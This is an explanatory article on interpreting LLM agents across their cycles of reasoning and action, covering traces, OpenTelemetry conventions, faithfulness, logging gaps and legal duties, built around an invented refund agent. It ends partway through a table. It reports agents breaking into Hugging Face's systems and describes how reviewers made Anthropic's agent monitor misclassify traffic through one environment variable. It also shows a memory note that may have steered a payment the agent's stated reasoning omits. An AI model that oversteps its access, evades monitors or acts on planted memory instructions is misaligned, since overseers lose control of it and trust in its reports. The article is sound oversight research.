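# Cycle interpretability: explaining what deployed LLM agents do from their cycles of reasoning and action

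## The agent's loop and what an explanation of it must answer

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) inside a program that lets it call tools repeatedly to pursue a goal. A coding agent opens files, edits them and runs tests; a customer-service agent looks up orders and issues refunds. In each cycle, the model receives text and reasons, then the program carries out an action and returns the result. One task can take hundreds of cycles. Cycle interpretability is the attempt to explain what an agent did, and why, across all of its cycles.

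The field has no settled name. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes work on the transparency of agentic systems as scattered, and the terms "trajectory-level explainability", "system-level interpretability" and "agent observability" largely overlap. "Agentic interpretability" usually means something different. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a conversation of several turns in which an LLM forms a picture of what its user knows and uses that picture to help the user understand the LLM. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals, and concedes that conversation is poorly suited to high-stakes work if the model might be deceptive. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the phrase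 for the interpretability of agents, and *Agentic-imodels* (2026) concerns statistical models that agents, rather than people, can read easily.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else, including building the model's context, running its tool calls and determining when to stop. In the prompt, the Codex harness places the list of available tools, the permissions for running shell commands, any instructions from configuration files and the current working directory ahead of the user's request. The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The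 loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool call.

Codex sends the entire history with every request, and the model can use information from earlier cycles only if the harness includes it. The history cannot grow indefinitely because a model can process only a limited number of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) in one call. Past a threshold, Codex compacts the history by replacing it with a shorter list, which includes an encrypted item that carries information from the earlier conversation. Many agents also have a longer-term memory, such as a file of notes or a database, from which the harness or a tool call can bring text into a later run.

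The same model receives a different input if the harness changes its tool list or drops a sentence during compaction. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats any test of an agent as a test of the harness and model together, and an explanation of an agent must also cover both.

### The trajectory and the trace

The usual notation comes from reinforcement learning. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as

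$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, o_t, \ldots, s_T)$$

where $s_t$ is the agent's internal state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, including any tool call, and $o_t$ is the observation, meaning whatever the environment sends back. This sequence is the trajectory. Success and failure belong to the trajectory as a whole, and a run in which every single action looks sensible can still end badly.

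A trace is a record of the trajectory. Anthropic uses the two words interchangeably, which does little harm in a test lab with complete logging. In deployment the difference matters, because a record can omit things or be wrong. Codex, for instance, returns the model's reasoning to the user's machine as a short summary plus an encrypted block. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may write "Your flight has been booked" at the end of its transcript, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

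An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. An online shop has cut its refund window from 60 days to 30, but the old policy document is still in the store of files that its refund agent consults. A customer asks for money back. The trace has four cycles:

| Cycle | Written reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the refund rules. | Open the refund policy | Refunds within 60 days of purchase |
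| 2 | Now the date of the order. | Look up the order | Purchased 45 days ago |
| 3 | Any notes on this customer? | Read memory | "Approve this customer's refunds" |
| 4 | 45 days is within the 60-day policy, so the refund is allowed. | Issue the refund | Payment sent |

The model then writes a confirmation to the customer and the loop stops. Under the current rule, the shop should have refused. The trace doesn't show this because it contains only the policy the agent read. The reasoning in cycle 4 also omits the memory note, which the agent had read one step earlier.

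### Why an account of one output is not an account of a run

Most explanation methods were developed for a fixed mapping $y = f(x)$, to identify which parts of $x$ mattered. SHAP, among the best known, gives each of $n$ input features a share of the credit for a prediction by comparing results across the $2^n$ possible combinations of features. If such a method worked perfectly on the model's output in cycle 4 and put the weight on "60 days" and "45 days", it would explain that output but not how a policy no longer in force came to be in the context.

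The structure of the loop accounts for the gap. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, write a step as three functions:

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = f_{\text{env}}(E_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest observation as tokens, $h_t$ is the accumulated history, $\pi$ is the rule that maps history to action, and $E_t$ is the state of the environment. Since $h_t$ contains $h_{t-1}$, an observation from the first cycle can affect every later decision. Since each action changes $E$, it also changes what the agent will observe next. In the refund run, the figure of 60 days arrives in cycle 1 and has no visible effect for two cycles, but the agent's argument in cycle 4 rests on it. Zhu and colleagues sketch a longer example, in which a misperception at step $t$ narrows the reasoning at $t+2$, biases the choice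 of tool at $t+4$ and leads to a visible failure at $t+7$. An analyst who studied only the failed step would miss the misperception that caused it.

Errors can also cause further errors more directly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, an effect it calls self-conditioning. One mid-sized model, Gemma3 12B, performed better when the experimenters let it see only the most recent turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which retells the experiments, notes that self-conditioning appeared regardless of model size but vanished in thinking mode, when the model reasons before it answers. The effect may therefore matter little for agents that reason before each action. Errors can also compound regardless of how the model responds to its past mistakes, because a wrong edit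 to a file stays there for whatever reads the file next.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation experimentally. On an ordinary classification task, attribution methods gave stable rankings of features (a rank correlation of 0.86). For agents, they took runs from two benchmarks, airline customer service and web assistance, and had an LLM judge read each trace, without knowing the result, and mark which behavioural rules the agent had broken. Failures to keep track of the state of the task were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and were associated with a 49% lower probability of success. Attribution could show which kinds of behaviour generally accompanied success, but could not reliably identify the rule that a given run had broken. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since attribution over the traits of whole runs cannot identify a particular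 step, and the figures on state tracking are correlations that depend on the judge's labels. The results still support the narrower conclusion that a ranking of what matters on average does not explain what went wrong in a particular run.

Some causes lie outside the model. In the refund run, for example, the earliest fault is a file that nobody deleted. A website may also change between two visits, and Aghzal and colleagues point out that identical computations inside the model then lead to different outcomes. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake reaches the next as an ordinary observation.

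### The case for system-level interpretability, and a reply

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues develop this line of thought in *Position: Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, ICML. They argue that interpretability for agents should study the trajectory, the assignment of responsibility and the life of the system in deployment. They claim that interpretation methods should develop alongside agents rather than after a failure, that opacity occurs at distinct layers which each need their own tools, and that interpretation should continue throughout the deployment lifecycle because a single audit would come too early or too late.

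Part of the case for cycle interpretability is that explanations of separate components are hard to combine. In their earlier paper, Zhu and colleagues imagine an investigator with a saliency map from an agent's vision module, attention weights from its reasoning and a log of its tool calls. The map describes pixels, the weights describe tokens and the log describes actions, so the investigator has no common scale for working out which component went wrong. SHAP doesn't solve this by treating the modules as features, because it needs to evaluate the system with any subset of features missing, and an agent can't plan without the input its perception module provides.

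Their proposed framework, ATLIS (Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack), crosses five layers of analysis with five stages of deployment. A project page of the Vector Institute, the Toronto research institute where most of the authors work, lists the layers: monitoring behaviour, analysing circuits inside the model, connecting those two, analysing coordination among agents, and overseeing safety. Lightweight monitoring runs all the time, and more intensive analysis starts when an incident requires it. In an example that illustrates the framework but does not test it, a hospital agent's referrals to palliative care diverge from what they should be. Monitoring flags the drift, and deeper analysis traces it to how the system weighted its memory and handed work over. Since the cause lies in interactions over time, a study of any single output would miss it.

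The same approach works well on the refund. It finds the stale document, the memory note with no expiry date and the lack of any check before payment, and the shop can fix all three by the afternoon. But the model's context at cycle 4 contained two grounds for paying, the policy and the note, and a map of the system does not show which of them it acted on. Aghzal and colleagues argue that many agent failures originate in the plan that the model pursues over a trajectory, and that the computations inside the model, the subject of mechanistic interpretability, need to be explained. *Beyond the Black Box* adds that all existing observability methods are external to the model, and that logs are available only after it has acted.

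The reply shows a need, but not that anyone can meet it. Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge that their own field's standard tools assume that the responsible mechanism sits in a few places, that a fixed baseline exists for comparison and that the causes are inside the model. All three assumptions hold less well for agents. The two camps also disagree less than their titles suggest. ATLIS has a layer for circuits, and the position paper objects only to studying internal mechanisms alone. They still disagree about where to look first. A shop with one bad refund should plainly start with the system. But if the model itself lets memory notes override policies, its developer can't fix the fault by cleaning up one shop's files, because every other customer would still have it.

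### Four questions

Much of the disagreement fades once one asks which question an explanation is meant to answer. There are at least four:

1. What happened?
2. Which step decided the outcome?
3. What moved the agent at that step?
4. Why is the model disposed to act that way?

A good trace shows much of what happened, but not all of it. An investigator also needs the 30-day rule, which isn't in the trace, to describe the refund as a mistake, and the payment records to be sure that money moved.

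Finding the step that decided the outcome is harder, because a trace lists events without ranking them. *LEDGER* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing agents, notes that a record of events can be complete and still not show which of them bear on a given conclusion. *Atlas* (2026), which presents another such tool, began by studying how scientists make sense of long agent runs they had not watched. Recovering the consequential decisions was one of the three difficulties it identified.

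The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. The trace of the refund run is not enough to identify it, because it does not show how much the note influenced the agent. If the agent ignores notes of this kind, the current policy in cycle 1 would have led it to refuse, so cycle 1 is decisive. If the note would have been enough by itself, no single step is decisive. The agent would still pay because of the note if only the policy were corrected, and because of the 60-day policy if only the note were deleted, so stopping the refund takes both corrections. Running the agent again with one entry changed could distinguish the two cases.

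One question about this particular payment is whether the policy, the note or some mixture of the two led to the agent's action at cycle 4. The written reasoning cites the policy. That is some evidence that the policy mattered, but the reasoning is the model's own report, which is why Chaduvula and colleagues call such reports "necessary but insufficient".

If the note caused the action, we still need to explain the disposition behind it: why this model lets a line in a memory file override a company rule, and whether it would do so for a larger sum or with a note from a stranger. No single trace can settle this, however detailed, because the explanation must also cover runs that have not taken place. The evidence has to come from many runs, from the model's internals or from what is known of its training.

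### Faithful, plausible, and faithful to the trace

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the two terms that most of this literature relies on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the behaviour. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. For example, if a second model is trained on explanations written by people and then comments on the first model's decisions, its comments will sound right, but there is no guarantee that they describe how the first model made those decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two properties, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

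Work on agents has added a weaker standard, which Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) call "trace-faithful" in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. Their system may treat a task requirement as settled only if it can cite a specific logged action or observation. They do not claim to judge whether the agent's final answer was correct, and they assume that the log holds enough to reconstruct the run. This standard is useful because it rules out invented steps and an auditor can check it line by line.

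The explanation "The agent paid because the order was 45 days old and the policy allows 60" is plausible, and it is faithful to the trace, since cycles 1, 2 and 4 support every part of it. But whether it is faithful depends on what produced the payment. If the note did, the explanation is false, although its statements about the log are true. The explanation "The agent paid because a note told it to approve this customer's refunds" is not faithful to the trace, which shows that the agent read the note but contains nothing that links the note to the payment. A careful auditor would therefore strike it out, even though it could be the faithful explanation.

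Nobody has a direct measure of faithfulness to settle such cases. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed metric and suggested that training on human approval may push models towards explanations that please people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, because researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and give results that vary with the task and the model. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend a practical check, which is to compare what an agent wrote with what it did and look for discrepancies. This check finds none in the refund run, because the reasoning cites the policy, the policy as the agent read it permits the payment, and the agent then makes the payment.

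## What production systems record, and who can see it

The trace of the refund run contained the text of everything the agent read and wrote. Production systems often keep much less. With common default settings, the trace would show that the agent opened a policy, looked up an order, read its memory and paid, and how long each step took, but it would not include the text of the policy, the order or the note.

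### A trace as nested spans

The structure of most agent traces comes from distributed tracing, which software engineers use to follow one request through many programs. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation. A span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it (its parent) and a set of named fields called attributes. Viewing software uses the parent identifiers to arrange the spans in a tree.

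OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting this kind of data, publishes conventions that fix the names of spans and attributes for generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows them at work in a trace from Copilot, the coding assistant in the VS Code editor. An `invoke_agent` span covers the run, and inside it are a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The refund run comes to ten spans:

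```
invoke_agent refund-agent
├── chat shop-model             cycle 1: model asks for the policy
├── execute_tool open_policy
├── chat shop-model             cycle 2: model asks for the order
├── execute_tool look_up_order
├── chat shop-model             cycle 3: model asks for its notes
├── execute_tool read_memory
├── chat shop-model             cycle 4: model asks for the payment
├── execute_tool issue_refund
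└── chat shop-model             model writes to the customer
```

The conventions grade each attribute, from required through recommended to opt-in. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of a tool is recommended, but its arguments and its result are opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* likewise makes the system instructions and all messages to and from the model opt-in. For the refund run, the split looks roughly like this:

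| Span | Normally present | Present only if the shop opts in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | Agent name and version, model, conversation identifier, token counts | System instructions, messages, list of available tools |
| `chat` in cycle 4 | Model, token counts, reason the model stopped | The policy, order and note as the model received them; its request to pay |
| `execute_tool open_policy` | Tool name, identifier of the call, duration | "Refunds within 60 days of purchase" |
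| `execute_tool read_memory` | Tool name, identifier of the call, duration | "Approve this customer's refunds" |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | Tool name, identifier of the call, duration | Order number and amount; "Payment sent" |

An investigator with only the middle column would see an agent take sensible steps in a sensible order, but would find neither of the two possible grounds for the payment. If someone at the shop has since replaced the old policy file, the investigator also can't recover what the agent read.

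Even with every field filled in, the tree records only which operation started which. The 60-day figure passed from cycle 1 to the decision in cycle 4, but the tree doesn't link those two spans because neither started the other.

### A standard still in draft

OpenTelemetry has not finished its GenAI conventions. It created a separate repository for them in May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) found that the repository still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August. Content capture remains opt-in under the conventions. Wang works for a company that sells software for routing model traffic, but the status is easy to check. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, considers the core concepts settled but warns that names and structures may still change.

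For an investigator, the draft status is mostly an inconvenience. OpenTelemetry asks existing recording libraries to keep their old version of the conventions unless the user requests the new one, so two parts of one company may record the same kind of event under different names. A search for failed tool calls under one name can then miss those recorded under the other. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness*, an online overview of the field, describes a second standard, OpenInference from the monitoring company Arize, as both complementing OpenTelemetry's conventions and competing with them.

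Coding agents also differ in what they export. According to OpenTelemetry, Copilot emits full traces, Codex emits log events and summary metrics, and Anthropic's Claude Code emits metrics and log events, with traces in beta. Copilot leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless the user turns on a setting to include them.

### What the model had in front of it

Prompts and system messages help show what the agent knew and what its instructions were when it acted. Under the conventions, recording software should keep messages in the order the harness sent them, but it may shorten or filter them. The exact input to each call matters because if a log keeps only the new messages from each cycle, nobody can tell which sentences the harness had dropped through compaction before the agent decided.

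The list of available tools shows what else the agent could have done. Without it, an engineer can't tell whether the refund agent ignored a tool for checking the current policy or never had one. OpenTelemetry recommends against recording this list by default because it can be large. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* suggests tagging each trace with the version of the prompt template and a hash, a short fingerprint, of the agent's configuration. These tags take less space than the full list and let an engineer see that something changed between Monday's runs and Tuesday's. To see what changed, the company must also have kept the old configuration.

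Retrieved documents show where a claim in the agent's reasoning came from. The conventions have a separate `retrieval` span for searches of a document store, but recording the search query and the documents is opt-in. Even if the shop opts in, the record may not include the documents' text. Each document's entry should include at least an identifier and a relevance score, so a compliant entry could be just "refund-policy, 0.95". The shop would then know which file the agent found, but without a version number it might not know what the file said at the time.

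The refund trace shows the agent reading the note from memory, but not where the note came from. An earlier run may have written it, or a member of staff may have typed it in. Wang lists memory operations in the current conventions, but older versions had no name for them, so a memory read would appear as an ordinary tool call. In a post published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, a team that runs agents in production recommends logging every memory operation to a record that nobody can edit afterwards. For the refund case, that record would need to name the run or person that wrote each note. Otherwise, the shop could show that the note existed but not know whether an employee, another agent or the customer had put it there.

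### What the agent did and what came back

A tool's name shows what kind of action the agent took, and its arguments give the details, such as the order number and amount of a refund. The output is the best evidence of what the agent observed, and investigators can use it to check whether the agent did what it later claimed. Recording arguments and outputs is opt-in, so a standard trace can prove that the agent called `issue_refund` but not that it refunded the right order.

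Some companies clean tool outputs before recording them. The team in the CNCF post removes sensitive data, which is sensible because people will read the log during incident reviews. But the log then no longer shows what the model read. For example, removing names from the memory note could hide that the note was about a different customer.

A tool call may also have no span. According to OpenTelemetry, application code often runs tools directly, and developers should add spans by hand for calls that aren't recorded automatically. Some companies instead record at a gateway, a program through which they route their model traffic. Wang, whose employer sells one, points out that a gateway can't record local planning, document searches, tools that run inside the application or model calls that bypass it. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

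Errors show where a run met an obstacle, such as a timeout or an expired certificate. The conventions require an error type if an operation fails, but an engineer can't learn from the type alone what the agent saw, and the field for a tool's result covers only successful calls. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* recommends that tools return errors in a fixed structure rather than as free text, so that engineers can count each kind. Error records don't help with the refund, where every call succeeded. The team in the CNCF post observes that agents rarely crash cleanly, and instead loop or produce plausible output that is subtly wrong.

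Timing and token counts are the signals most likely to be kept, because they are small and contain no customer data. They can show whether a tool or the model was slow, and they expose loops in which an agent keeps making the same call without progress. The CNCF team's first alarm is for cost, and it flags any session that exceeds a multiple of the agent's rolling average. Such an alarm would miss a wrong refund, which costs about as much to produce as a right one. According to Greptime, version 1.41 of the conventions added a count of reasoning tokens. The count shows how much a model reasoned before it acted, but not the content of that reasoning.

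When agents call other agents, the investigator needs to know which of them introduced an instruction or an error. The work of a subagent, an agent that another agent starts for part of a task, should appear as spans nested under the parent's. This requires the request to include the trace's identifier. The conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, cover how to pass the identifier on. If one program along the way drops it, the run appears as two unrelated traces. If another company operates the second agent, the caller's trace may contain only a request, a duration and an answer.

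### Records from outside the loop

User corrections are often the first sign that a run went wrong. If the customer or a member of staff objects in the same conversation, the correction is another user message, and the log contains it only if the company records messages. Many corrections happen elsewhere, such as when an accountant reverses the payment or a programmer rewrites code the agent wrote the day before. The agent span has no field for these corrections, but it does have a conversation identifier, which other systems can store so that someone can match the reversal to the run. The conventions also define an event for evaluation results, with a score and an explanation, but Wang stresses that a person or program must supply the judgement.

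Operating-system and network logs can show what happened within a tool call. When a coding agent runs a script in a single call, the harness records one span with the command and its printed output. The operating system can record which programs the script started and which files it opened, and a network log can record which machines it contacted. These logs don't depend on the agent's account or on the harness, so they are especially useful when either might be wrong. But they rarely identify the conversation that led to an event, so an investigator has to match them to the trace by time or process number, which is difficult when many agents share one machine or account.

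### Reasoning, token probabilities and activations

The chain of thought is the only part of a normal trace that is presented as the agent's reasons for acting, though it may not be faithful. Many companies never receive it in full. Depending on the provider and the model, the harness may get the raw text, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing. Codex gets both a summary and an encrypted block.

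The company's log contains the encrypted block, which the model can draw on in the next cycle but nobody at the company can read. A summary is readable but may omit the most important sentence. Suppose the refund agent's raw reasoning in cycle 4 had included "and the note approves this customer anyway". A summary such as "Checked the order against the policy and approved the refund" would be accurate but would leave out the shop's best clue. OpenTelemetry cannot recover the missing reasoning, since its spans contain only what the harness receives.

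Token probabilities show how strongly the model favoured each token over the alternatives, so in principle they could reveal whether it nearly chose not to make the payment. They are less informative when the model reasons first. Once it has written "so the refund is allowed", it will probably request the payment with near certainty. Any real hesitation would have come earlier in the reasoning, which the provider may withhold. A company can store these probabilities only if its provider returns them, and OpenTelemetry's attribute list for agents has no field for them.

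Activations could help explain what led the agent to act as it did at a given step, and perhaps why the model is disposed to act that way. Only whoever runs the model can record them, and storing them all would be impractical for almost everyone. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, produces 2 megabytes of activations per token, so a run of 50,000 tokens would need 100 gigabytes. To store less, whoever runs the model can apply a probe during the run and keep only its scores, or save the tokens and recompute the activations later. Recomputing them requires the exact text and the same version of the model, so the ordinary trace still has to be complete.

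### Who can see what

The table assumes that a developer hosts the model on its own servers and another company builds an agent on it.

| Signal | Model developer | Company running the agent | End user | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tool calls and outputs | What the harness sends, for as long as the developer keeps it | All of it, if the company records it | The conversation and any steps on display | Copies that the company or developer provides |
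| Memory and document store | Only the parts that enter a prompt | All of it | Usually nothing | Copies or supervised access |
| System and network logs | Its own servers | Its own machines | Own computer, if the agent runs there | Copies or supervised access |
| Chain of thought | Raw text | Raw text, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing | What the company passes on | What the developer agrees to share |
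| Token probabilities | Yes | Only if the developer returns them | No | What the developer agrees to share |
| Activations | Yes, at a cost | No | No | Only with the developer's help |

No single party has all the information. The shop can't inspect the model, and the developer, who can, doesn't know that the shop's policy changed last month. If the shop ran an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own machines, it would also have the raw reasoning, the probabilities and the activations, and the developer would see nothing.

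Most third-party evaluators of advanced models have worked through an external interface, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. That interface lets them study how a model responds to tests, but not what agents have been doing inside the company that built it. The paper argues for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work at the developer with access like an employee's.

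There have been two outside reviews so far. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the second review, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts than they first received, and leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

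The request for more transcripts shows why being on site helps. An investigator who receives a folder of traces by email has little way to tell what is missing. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer's systems change constantly, so a copy prepared for remote evaluators may not match the original. But developers have reasons to hesitate, since evaluators would see trade secrets and might find things the developer doesn't want made public. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host such assessments.

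### Gaps in coverage

A company may record its agents' activity well and still fail to examine some of it. Charnock and colleagues describe one such flaw that METR found at Anthropic, where the monitoring system must identify which requests come from internal agents. METR could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic by changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads from its surroundings when it starts. The misclassification greatly reduced the chance that a monitor would look at the traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Agents that run shell commands can often set such variables themselves, so a setting like this is a poor basis for oversight.

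Charnock and colleagues also report that the Hugging Face incident exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring during internal testing, and that Anthropic at first failed to detect cyber incidents in its own tests. During testing, developers deliberately try out dangerous capabilities and sometimes relax the usual restrictions. The share of an organisation's agent traffic that is monitored would therefore be a poor measure of this risk unless the organisation also reported which activities were unmonitored.

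More data probably goes missing for routine reasons. Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry recommends that recording software supply a few attributes, such as the type of operation and the model's name, when a span begins, so that a sampling rule can use them. But nobody knows then how the run will end, so a company that keeps one trace in a hundred on this basis will lose the traces of about 99 of every 100 bad refunds. Agents also send their traces in the background so that a fault in the logging system doesn't stop their work. The CNCF team recommends this design and accepts that some records will be lost if the logging system goes down.

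### Reasons to record less

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving content out by default: the cost of storage, regulatory requirements, and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. It suggests recording full text on the spans mainly where volume is manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met, for instance before release. In production, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference on the span, which lets an engineer investigate a slow tool without opening a customer's messages.

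The cost grows faster than the length of a run would suggest. Codex and similar agents send the whole history with every call, so a log that keeps each input in full stores the early text again and again. If each cycle adds $k$ tokens and the harness never compacts the history, the inputs over $n$ cycles add up to

$$k(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

A run of 100 cycles at 1,000 tokens each takes 5.05 million tokens of storage to hold 100,000 tokens of distinct text. Storing each piece once, along with a list of the pieces in each call, avoids most of the duplication and keeps the exact inputs.

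Privacy risks are harder to remove through engineering. Even the refund agent handles purchase histories, and agents with access to email or medical files handle far more sensitive data. The CNCF team warns that an audit log full of credentials and personal details becomes a liability. A record may also reach people its owner did not intend to see it. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's forensic report on a data breach.

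Companies can keep just the details an investigator is likely to need. For the refund, the policy's version number, the order date and the text of the note would cover most of them and take up a few hundred bytes. But someone has to decide what to keep before the first bad refund.

### Making the agent declare a reason

A proposal for coding agents would put a short explanation inside the tool call. To run a shell command, the agent must fill in two extra fields, one for the type of act and one for the reason. The type comes from a fixed list of seven: collecting information, making a change meant to last, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work, setting up, reverting an earlier change and cleaning up. If a field is missing or the reason is too short, the harness refuses to run the command. For a hypothesis test, the agent must also state the belief being tested and what would refute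 it.

An agent's declaration of why it is running a command adds information that a command log lacks. A programmer's agent may run the same test suite once to test a theory about a bug and again to confirm that the work is finished. The two log entries are identical, so only the declaration distinguishes them. The harness can also check some declarations without understanding the task. For example, it can reject a call that deletes a file if the agent declared that it was only collecting information. The company keeps the declaration even if the provider withholds the model's reasoning.

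The reason is still the agent's own statement. The agent has to commit to it before seeing the result, which is an advantage over an explanation requested afterwards. But a model can write a plausible reason for a bad command, and every declaration uses tokens. In the refund run, the agent would probably have declared that the order fell within the 60-day policy, repeating its written reasoning without mentioning the note. The declaration might also not reach the log, because the reason is an argument of a tool call and OpenTelemetry makes recording those arguments opt-in.

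Declarations are more useful when the harness can check them against external facts. The shop could require `issue_refund` to include the version number of the policy that permits the payment. The harness would compare that number with the current policy's and block the refund because they differ. The shop still wouldn't know whether the policy or the note had led the agent to attempt the refund.

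### Duties to keep logs and to explain

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include AI for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside that category. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As amended in 2026, the Act applies these duties from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

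Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but, outside remote biometric identification, doesn't specify which fields they must contain. It doesn't mention tool outputs or the chain of thought. A company could therefore argue that a trace with names, times and errors is enough, although it would reveal little about a risk that comes from what the agent read.

Article 86 gives deployers a reason to keep a fuller record. It applies to decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, if an agent rejected a job applicant, a default trace would show that it opened the application, searched the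 company's hiring criteria and recorded a rejection. The employer could describe the procedure from that trace, but to explain the main elements of the decision it would also need the criteria as the agent read them and what the agent wrote about the applicant. If the applicant asks after more than six months, the employer may have deleted even the default trace.

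## Turning a trace into an account of what the agent did

A company with a complete trace still has to turn it into an account that a customer, manager or auditor can read. The simplest way is to give the whole trace to an LLM and ask what the agent did. When Vineis and colleagues tried this on 548 traces, the model failed to produce a summary for 99 of them, even with up to 20 attempts at each. Some traces exceeded the limit of about 250,000 tokens on the free service they used. A paid plan might have reduced these failures, but it would not have corrected the summaries the model did produce. Human raters checked 23 of those and judged about half of them unfaithful to the trace.

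Their alternative is to build a table of the run, check every entry against the trace, and then have a model write prose using only the table.

### From a log to a table of requirements

The method first converts the log into a standard form, a sequence of steps, each with an action and its observations. It assigns each observation one of six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. Tool inputs and tool outputs have separate types because the agent writes the inputs and the environment returns the outputs.

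An LLM then splits the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to check independently. If a user asks for the populations of two cities, each population is a separate requirement. A requirement can also concern the answer's form, such as being one word long. The method allows new requirements to appear during a run, but in their experiments, Vineis and colleagues fixed all the requirements at the start.

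For each requirement $r$ and each step $t$, the table holds three yes-or-no entries. The first, $\beta_t(r)$, is whether the agent behaves as if the requirement were settled. The method infers this from the agent's next action:

$$\beta_t(r) = f_\beta(a_{t+1}, r)$$

If the agent has looked up the first city and its next action is to look up the second, it is treating the first population as known. The other two entries are internal evidence, $\epsilon^{\text{int}}_t(r)$, which comes from the agent's own text, such as its reflections and the inputs it wrote for tools, and external evidence, $\epsilon^{\text{ext}}_t(r)$, which comes from what the environment returned.

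An LLM proposes these entries, and for every "yes" it must give a pointer to a place in the trace. Ordinary code then discards any "yes" whose pointer leads nowhere or to the wrong type of item. For example, a tool output can't support a claim about the agent's behaviour. An optional check tests whether the cited text entails the requirement. If no valid pointer remains, the entry stays at "no". Code can confirm that a cited item exists, but deciding whether its text supports the requirement still requires interpreting the text, and that interpretation can be wrong.

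Three yes-or-no entries allow eight combinations, and each has a label:

| Agent acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence |
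| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition |

Vineis and colleagues count the first four labels as agreement between behaviour and evidence and the last four as mismatches. Counting Self Grounded as agreement is generous, because an agent that wrote "the order qualifies" without looking anything up, and then paid, could get that label.

In the last stage, an LLM turns the table into a short explanation of each step and a summary of the run. The LLM receives only the table and may refer only to requirements, actions and observations in it.

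### The refund run in labels

Suppose the method splits the customer's request for a refund into three requirements. The labels would come out roughly like this:

| Requirement | After cycle 1 (next: look up order) | After cycle 2 (next: read memory) | After cycle 3 (next: pay) | After cycle 4 (next: write to customer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the refund window | Externally Grounded | Externally Grounded | Externally Grounded | Fully Grounded |
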